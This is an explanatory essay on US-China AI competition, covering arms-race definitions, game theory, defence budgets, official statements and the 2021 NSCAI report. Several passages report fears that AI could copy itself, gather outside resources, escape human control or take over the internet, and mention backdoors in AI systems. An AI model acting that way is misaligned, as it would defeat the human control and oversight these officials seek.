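# Whether the United States and China can avoid an AI arms race

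## What would count as an AI arms race

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and the armed forces of both are adopting it. Politicians and journalists often call the rivalry an AI arms race. In the stricter sense, an arms race occurs when two rivals each build up military capability faster than they otherwise would because of the other. A state that modernises its forces for reasons unrelated to a rival is not in an arms race, however much it spends, and neither is a state whose rival does not respond to its buildup.

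Restraint, the alternative to an arms race, means deliberately choosing not to build, field or use an AI capability, or choosing to do so more slowly. A government that holds back alone may fall behind. Whether the United States and China can avoid an arms race therefore depends on what would make it safe enough for each to match the other's restraint.

In *AI and Arms Races*, James Lewis, a technology scholar at the think tank CEPA, traces the term "arms race" to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building warships against one another. It came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. In those races, observers could count ships or missiles and tell roughly who was ahead. Nobody can do that with AI, and some of the disagreement about whether a race exists comes from people looking at different contests.

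### Three contests under one name

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, advise commanders and steer drones. The most autonomous weapons can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Restraint in this military contest means limiting which systems a force fields and how it uses them. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes a 2016 speech in which Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised a hard case for restraint. In his scenario, a rival hands decisions to machines that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly, while American machines still only help humans. Restraint would mean keeping a human in the decision and accepting the delay. That delay would put American forces at a disadvantage in combat, perhaps within seconds, and the rival would struggle to confirm from outside that a drone's software really does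 wait for a person.

Companies rather than armies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers believe whoever first reaches superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all tasks, might be able to take over the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people at most mental work but falls short of superintelligence. Declining to start that programme would be restraint, and so would training the next large model a year later than planned. In both cases the government would give up time rather than weapons, and how much that matters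 depends on whether superintelligence is near and whether anyone could control it.

The race can also be for commercial and industrial leadership. Lewis thinks AI competition is mostly of this kind, with dozens of private firms seeking profit, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of who is winning. Restraint in this race would be ordinary regulation, such as making companies test a product before they sell it, which would delay the product by some months and perhaps lose them some customers. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and warned against "European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats arguments like his, which use the race against China to justify light rules at home, as standard in American politics.

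Coming second commercially would make a country poorer before it made it weaker, but over decades that difference shrinks. Scharre notes that China's share of world manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 percent, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

The contests also share suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found in *China’s Military AI Wish List* that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, was seeking AI from commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. A promise to hold back on weapons would still leave those vendors free to improve the underlying technology, which is one reason it might not reassure a rival much.

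### Compute

All three contests draw on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Rendall and colleagues describe deep learning, the method that has dominated the field for at least a decade, as a way of turning ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance. A state with more compute can train stronger models and run more copies of them at once.

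Unlike ideas and code, compute is also physical. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. Probasco and colleagues report evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips and is using Chinese language models trained on American chips. They conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA modernise.

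Lewis disputes that there is any "chokepoint" at which one side can deny AI to the other, because a competitor can combine weaker chips or find workarounds in software. The two positions are closer than they sound, because workarounds take money and time, so a shortage of good chips can slow a country down without stopping it. The length of the delay matters a great deal in a contest to reach a capability first, but less for a drone that runs on a modest model.

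### Why two cautious governments might race

Two states can end up arming against each other even when neither wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this mechanism in 1978 as the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Work's example fits this pattern, because if American commanders automate to protect their ships from fast missiles, Chinese commanders face a faster opponent and have a reason to automate too.

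Scharre complicates this with an argument from another political scientist, Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and arming is sometimes rational even though the rival will arm in response. Arming does harm when the response cancels the gain or leaves both sides with a worse kind of war. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much advantage.

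Two simple games show different reasons why restraint might fail. In each, the American and Chinese governments choose between racing and holding back, and both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing gains an advantage over a rival that holds back and avoids defeat by one that races. So both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other.

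In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and prefers to race only if the other races. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who suspects that his partner will leave does better to hunt a hare alone. Two countries in this position can still end up racing if they doubt each other's restraint, even though neither is tempted to exploit it.

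In an assurance game, good evidence that a rival is holding back can be enough to prevent a race, because it removes the only reason to race. It is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a government that sees its rival holding back will also see a chance to get ahead. Restraint then requires a deterrent to cheating, such as a penalty or the prospect that the rival will race in response.

The game the United States and China are playing probably depends on the contest and on what officials believe. A race to build a weapon that reacts faster and works reliably looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but a race towards superintelligence may not. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing towards superintelligence risks humans losing control of the technology altogether. A government that accepted this would see little point in winning, while one that thought the danger was science fiction would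 see an ordinary prize. The two governments could therefore be playing different games without knowing it.

### The quarrel over the label

Many specialists dislike the phrase "AI arms race". Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* in response to the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who had said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing one to China. They called the framing "both wrong and counterproductive". Machine learning, they argued, is a set of tools with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to generating symphonies, so it is far from clear what "winning" would mean. They also expected AI to improve existing weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. They considered the framing counterproductive because a country that believes it is in an arms race will share less data and software, even for purposes such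 as disaster response. They still wanted the United States to lead in military AI, and they backed a call by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, for talks with China and Russia.

Scharre put the case more precisely using Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. It requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic causes. The states must also be roughly comparable in capability and have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on comparability and interdependence, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government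 estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, finds that scholars broadly agree with Scharre that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They also agree that the wider competition could contain an arms race in military applications. That seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement.

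Scharre also argues that the label can help bring a race about. In Foreign Affairs (2019) he had already argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into service. The 2021 article illustrates the rush with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The example is good evidence that haste kills people but weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, since the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and the account mentions no foreign competitor.

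*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter version of the charge, which calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction promoted by Western actors, many of whom stand to profit from it, and describes the actual race to general intelligence as one among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn Washington against provoking it. Both points concern frontier AI and do not address what the two militaries are doing.

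### What the military budgets show

People who still call the competition an arms race can reply that budgets are a poor measure of its dangers, and most of their argument comes from Scharre. Two armies can push each other into faster and less controllable warfare without spending much. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", and American ones of "hyperwar", a point at which combat outpaces human decisions. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms automated to keep up with each other and contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but no regulator has authority over states. The other danger, skipping tests, saves money, so it would not show up as higher spending either.

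The Pentagon's requests for AI funding, though, are no longer "modest". For fiscal year 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, its first dedicated budget line for them, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). That was about 1.3 percent of its total request. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", or 7 percent of a $1.45 trillion total. The categories don't match exactly from year to year. More than half of the new figure, $53.6 billion, is for drones, including $14.4 billion for defences against drones. Another $46 billion would buy computing infrastructure for AI. Even without the drones, the remaining $48.9 billion is nearly ten times the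 2020 estimate.

The $102.5 billion is only a request, however, and all of it sits in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately from the regular defence bill. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion of it for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). A month later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget and lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

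On these figures, the United States could cross Wallace's threshold but China would not, and his test requires both to cross it together. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* puts the full American request 44 percent above the previous year, far beyond the threshold even after inflation. The Senate's $1.1 trillion is close to the $1.09 trillion that CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* gives for American defence and related outlays in 2026, though the two totals cover somewhat different accounts. China announced a 7 percent rise for 2026, before inflation. Its official figures leave out a good deal, but the outside estimates that CSIS reports also show growth of a little over 7 percent a year, from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025 after inflation. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race.

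Total spending can also obscure an AI arms race, because a military could race hard on a flat budget by moving money from other weapons to AI. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the extra money sought through reconciliation did not come through, the department would weigh how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

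The Chinese share for AI is much harder to determine. From contracts awarded in 2020, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the PLA was likely spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a figure it offered as a minimum. Newer CSET work by Probasco and colleagues covers more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they identified no major weapons systems in the collection. The public requests suggest many quick experiments, but they exclude classified purchases, so a large secret programme could also exist.

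The contracts reveal more about motive. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA emphasized countering perceived American advantages, with many requests for ways to detect US naval forces on and under the sea and to counteract US space systems. They advise Washington to respond with deception and counter-sensing technology, and see the PLA's short deadlines as another reason to speed up American weapons buying. That advice may well be sound, but it is also an example of the security dilemma, involving contracts too small to register in Wallace's test.

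## Why both governments might prefer restraint and still expect a race

Officials in both countries have described dangers that an AI race would make worse, but officials in both also want their own AI to advance quickly. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". The two governments do not fear the same things equally, though, and some of the motives attributed to them come from analysts rather than officials.

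### Losing control of advanced AI

Chinese regulators first wrote explicitly about losing control of AI in September 2024, in a safety framework overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China. They said they could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the newest framework they warn that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

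At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control" (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*).

The starkest Chinese statement came four months later in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. In English the phrase usually means AI improving itself faster and faster, though some Chinese readers take the original as a looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump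 on superintelligence*. The passage is unlikely to have been an editorial oversight, because the journal's website carried it again eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece on the dangers alone.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of software agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked for a joint slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump called the industry's concerns "a hoax" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026) and said the robots were not going to take over the world.

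He has sounded different at other times. In January 2025 he spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) took as a sign that he understood the risk. In November 2026, two months after the "hoax" remark, he said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails".

The most candid American statement is in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main policy document on AI. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reprints much of the plan with comments from CNAS researchers. The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to rely on in defence, where lives are at stake. It proposes research into why models behave as they do and how to control them, so that the United States can use AI systems "to their fullest potential"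 in national security, but it also calls for the armed forces to adopt more AI in the meantime.

### Escalation and misuse

Chinese officials and Party writers have also warned about war by mistake. 青原 wrote that automated command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. The Trump administration's nearest equivalent came that November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

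Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, had been asking for common rules on military AI for years. In a speech at Tsinghua University, which Zheng describes in *China-US relations*, she said that experts considered the weaponisation of AI inevitable and that countries therefore needed an international committee to work out norms. She and John Allen, a former NATO commander who was then president of the Brookings Institution, led unofficial talks from October 2019. They discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, and how humans should oversee the weapons. The series had reached 14 rounds by August 2026, according to CISS (2026), the Tsinghua centre that runs it with Brookings.

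Fu assumes that both militaries will have these weapons and looks for restraint in how they use them. This is much less demanding than halting the buildup. Two militaries could agree never to let AI strike a hospital or a nuclear command post and still arm against each other as fast as they could.

The two governments sound most alike on AI misuse by terrorists and criminals. In May 2026 Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Analysts especially worried about an attack on the global financial system, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The Qiushi essay contains a similar complaint about criminals who used AI in 2026 to break into the water and power networks of several cities. The Fudan paper notes that Bessent's focus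 on non-state actors moves the conversation away from what the two states might do to each other. That makes agreement easier, since neither side has to give up a capability of its own.

The rivalry makes even this shared aim harder to achieve. Developers in China have released powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which nobody can take back from a criminal who has a copy. The Trump administration also encourages open-weight models in its Action Plan, because they might become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Each government therefore has a reason to want its country's models used as widely as possible. But Chinese regulators may be having second thoughts. ChinaTalk cites a July 2026 Reuters report that they were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

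### Motives that analysts supply

Cost is an obvious reason for restraint, but analysts emphasize it more than officials do. Brundage and Werner point out that ten times as much computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so each further step costs more than the last. These rising costs should matter more to China, since American private investment in AI is about 23 times larger, according to the Stanford figures that the Fudan analysts cite. Asia Times (2026) reports that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its factories, varied industries and cost-conscious business owners. A government that believed this would see little to gain from an expensive contest to build the biggest model. However, Zhu no longer holds office, and he was talking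 about commerce.

Domestic control probably matters to Beijing as well. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six kinds of threat to China, including foreign-backed subversion and the technology contest between great powers (Trivium China, 2026). A party with these worries has reason to tightly control what its own companies release, but that control applies mainly to products that citizens use. Concern about chatbot output doesn't give the party a reason to hold back military drones, and fear of American subversion makes it more likely to try to keep up with the United States.

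Two Party publications have not supported a slowdown, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Beijing wants rules in order to gain time to catch up. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the Global Times, a tabloid under the People's Daily, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic had argued in May for closing the loopholes through which Chinese laboratories obtain advanced chips. The Qiushi essay does not call for a pause either. Its author objects to unilateral export controls, and ending them would help China catch up by letting it move faster.

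### Why each expects the other to race

Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins." The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by stating that America is in a race for "global dominance", and it predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain broad military and economic benefits. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS observed that the word "dominance" makes it harder to ask allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on it. The word presumably sounds worse to the Chinese government. Bessent has also said it is "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

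Chinese officials have their own evidence that a rival's lead in AI is dangerous. Chen wrote in his April article that the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, from identifying targets to supporting commanders' decisions, showed the technology's tremendous impact on future warfare. In September, The Straits Times reports, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a potentially serious danger to the computer systems China most depends on. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, likewise calls China's advanced AI "a serious and growing threat".

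American officials can also point to long-standing Chinese ambitions. China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan emphasised state-led development, coordinated with companies, according to Yicai Global's *AI governance isn't anti-innovation*. Seeking to lead an industry is not the same as planning to attack anyone, but state coordination makes it hard for foreigners to tell a commercial programme from a military one.

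Brundage and Werner suggest that if China came to see an American lead in AI as decisive, the Party could bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, target the bottlenecks in chip production or merge its AI sector behind a single national champion. They also think China could build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States could. In April 2025 they judged that Beijing did not yet see AI as a matter of the regime's survival. They advised Washington to reassure Beijing, before it did, that the United States did not intend to use AI to destabilise Party rule.

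Such reassurance is hard to believe because neither side can inspect the other's intentions, or even its products. Dille reports that in the Action Plan the administration directed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to look for backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider take control) in Chinese AI systems. Chinese officials have the same fear about American chips, which under export rules of January 2026 must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Both suspicions could be wrong, but a government that had planted no backdoors could not easily prove it.

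The same doubt affects proposals for common rules, because in this climate an offer of restraint looks like another attempt to gain an advantage. In the Action Plan, as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *The US aims to win the AI race*, American officials complained of Chinese influence in international bodies and of "vague 'codes of conduct'", and wanted to use those bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese writers worry about the reverse. CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) warns that governance should not become a tool for technological containment.

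#### Politics at home

Slowing down is also politically difficult at home. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law, but the administration proposed in its Action Plan to limit some federal funding for states with burdensome rules. Chilukuri read this as an attempt to achieve a similar effect. Opinion has since shifted, and Garekar found lawmakers under growing pressure to act before the November 2026 elections, though they had no firm plans.

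In his July speech, Xi likened AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a Xinhua commentary, says that a horse without reins may turn wild, but it also presents speed as necessary for development. A Chinese official who proposed slowing down could cite Xi's call for steadiness but would have to answer his call for speed.

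#### Companies that gain from the race

Many companies have an interest in how governments see the rivalry. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes both as examples of companies using the rivalry to argue for lighter rules. But Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China, whose share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20 percent to about 5 percent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown.

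Warnings about AI safety can also benefit the company that issues them. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established firm by holding back newer rivals. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) is more measured, arguing that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. A commercial motive would not make the warning false, and Amodei was asking for a slowdown that would apply to his own company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. But Amodei warned too that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which is a reason to keep racing.

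### What the two governments have been willing to limit

A government can easily warn about a danger without restraining itself. The Qiushi essay, for example, raises the possibility of human extinction but does not commit China to build anything more slowly. Its author recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and calls for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

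Rules that bind a country's own companies are better evidence of a preference for restraint. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Complying takes some effort and probably slows companies down somewhat. But the Cyberspace Administration regulates commercial products, so its guidelines don't help an American commander predict what the PLA will do.

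The United States has also imposed a limit, and did so more abruptly. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. The same month, his administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because it had no law specific to AI safety. So an administration that insists on winning held back a leading American product without asking China for anything in return. But the ban was short, and it restricted the use of finished models without slowing the development of the next ones.

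Trump's statements in November are harder to interpret. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump announced the joint guardrails. The two positions are compatible if he dislikes worldwide regulation but is open to a bargain with one rival, which is roughly what Brundage and Werner had hoped his taste for deals would produce. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how keeping humans in military decisions would work.

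Sceptics in each country suspect ulterior motives behind the other's friendly words. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, called the American approach to China a tactic for the midterm elections and predicted "toothless" clauses that would bring Washington the most political gain while giving up as little as possible. He also thought the United States wanted global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Bessent had given this reading some support when he said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into AI models and roll them out to the world.

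A sceptical American can tell a similar story about Beijing. China presents itself as the responsible power, founds an international AI organisation in Shanghai and signs partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Meanwhile, its spokesmen call for an end to the export controls that hold its companies back. On this view, China talks about human survival to make that request look respectable.

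Both stories are probably true in part, but selfish motives need not prevent an agreement. A government that keeps dangerous models away from criminals to protect its own banks will continue whether or not it likes its rival, so its promise to do so is easier to believe. With weapons or frontier AI, however, each government can see what it would lose by holding back, and neither has yet accepted a comparable loss.

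### Does racing without rules make a country safer?

Restraint may harm a country's security less than officials suppose, as Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race because gaining a month would do more for its security than the rules would. Many critics of this belief reject the race itself, but Abiri accepts the goal of national security and argues that cutting rules defeats it.

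Giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if three things are true, and Abiri disputes each of them. First, the speed must produce a lasting lead. Abiri argues that AI spreads like other software, so advantages disappear within months. Second, rules must slow companies down substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty about who is liable for harm, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. Third, the country must end up safer overall. Abiri thinks it would be more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, and later to biological weapons, as models helped small groups do work that once required a state laboratory. In the long run, Abiri argues, the country would be racing to deploy systems that nobody could control.

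If this is right, the United States should regulate AI whatever China does. It would be protecting itself, so it would not need to check that China was doing the same. Safety rules would no longer pose a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping them would be the better move whatever a rival did.

Trump said in September 2026 that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A fuller argument for racing is that a lead of a few months may be worth having if the leader can use the time to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before a rival can exploit them. The evidence that rules help innovation is also weaker than Abiri's argument requires. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and one review that Abiri cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small,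 which falls short of showing a benefit.

More seriously, the speed at which AI spreads also counts against Abiri's argument. If Chinese models are only months behind and anyone can download them, American rules cannot keep dangerous knowledge from a terrorist, who will use a Chinese model instead. Strict American rules would delay the danger by those few months, and after that protection would depend on China having similar rules. Abiri makes a good case for regulation, but on biological weapons it largely supports regulation by both countries.

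Abiri's argument is stronger for rules that guard a country against its own systems. Tests that catch an American model before it breaks out of a laboratory's network, and security measures that stop thieves from copying it, protect Americans even if China does neither. The Trump administration seems to accept some of this, since its Action Plan combines deregulation with evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, investment in biosecurity and preparation for AI accidents.

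A rule that delayed the next large model would be much harder to justify on Abiri's grounds, because the disadvantage it creates depends on how much a few months' lead matters. Chen Yixin's alarm about Mythos suggests that the Chinese security ministry thinks such a lead matters a good deal.

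## The 2021 commission's plan for competing with China

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the fullest official American argument for staying ahead of China in AI in its final report, which was published in March 2021 and runs to about 750 pages. Congress had created the commission through the defence policy act for fiscal year 2019. Its instructions, quoted in the report's *Preface*, were to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security. Congress also told it to consider ethics and the risks of military use, but the commission was always unlikely to recommend slowing down because its main task was to advance AI.

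Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and the vice-chair was Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had warned about rivals handing decisions to faster machines. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* pointed out that no commissioner came from a privacy or civil rights group. Several of these companies stood to gain from the commission's advice because they sold cloud computing, which it wanted the government to use much more.

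The members approved the report by consensus at a public meeting on 1 March. At the meeting, Work said this was not the time for "incremental toggles" to research budgets, according to Defense One (2021).

### A lead that was shrinking

The commission found that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and already the leader in some applications.

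The commissioners based this on Chinese work in facial recognition and language processing, a large output of respected research, and companies that built 5G networks around the world. They wrote that this progress worried them only because an authoritarian party hostile to American interests governed China. They also thought Beijing was better organised, because Chinese ministries, universities and companies worked from a set of AI plans, while American leaders praised AI in speeches but spent little on it. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* reports that federal spending on research of all kinds fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.61 percent in 2017.

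In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that China could surpass the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change". They also believed that advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first. Much of the plan's urgency depends on that belief. If early gains compound, a country that pauses for a year may fall behind by more than a year, so racing looks like the better move whatever the rival does. But a country loses much less by pausing if latecomers can catch up cheaply, as Abiri argues.

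### What the commission wanted to build

The commission thought no office in the White House was responsible for technology as a whole. The National Security Council handled security, the National Economic Council handled the economy, and a separate office advised on science. When they disagreed, for example about selling chips to China, the president had to settle the matter.

The commission therefore proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President and run day to day by a new assistant to the president. Schmidt and Work compared this to the creation of the National Security Council after the Second World War. The commission also drafted the executive order for the council. The council would have a year to produce a national technology strategy that set priorities for research, talent, export controls and work with allies. It would update the strategy annually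 and match agencies' budgets to it.

The council was also one of the cheapest proposals. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives the following amounts, all of them initial estimates.

| Purpose | Proposed funding |
|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year |
| AI research outside defence | $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, doubling annually to $32 billion in 2026 |
| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026, plus $30 million to set it up |
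| AI research at the Pentagon | $8 billion a year |
| Technology for the intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year for about ten years |
| Grants for chip factories | $15 billion in total |
| Chip research and packaging | about $19 billion from 2022 to 2026 |
| Second National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |

These amounts overlap because some of the research money would go through the new foundation. Schmidt and Work wanted $40 billion for federal AI research, apparently the sum of $8 billion for the Pentagon and $32 billion for other agencies. They called it a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

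#### Research and talent

The government spent just under $1 billion on AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2020, so the target for 2026 was more than thirty times as high. Meeting it would have brought AI funding close to that for biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health had $41 billion in 2020. Schmidt insisted that the money be new. The Trump administration had accepted an earlier recommendation to spend more on AI but had taken the money from other sciences, which Schmidt told Federal News Network was "precisely not what we wanted".

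The commissioners wanted public money because they thought private research had become too narrow. Companies were hiring professors away from universities, buying start-ups and concentrating on machine learning, the approach that suited their products. The proposed foundation would pay to turn science into working technology, and a national research infrastructure would give academics computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The government would also triple the number of national AI research institutes.

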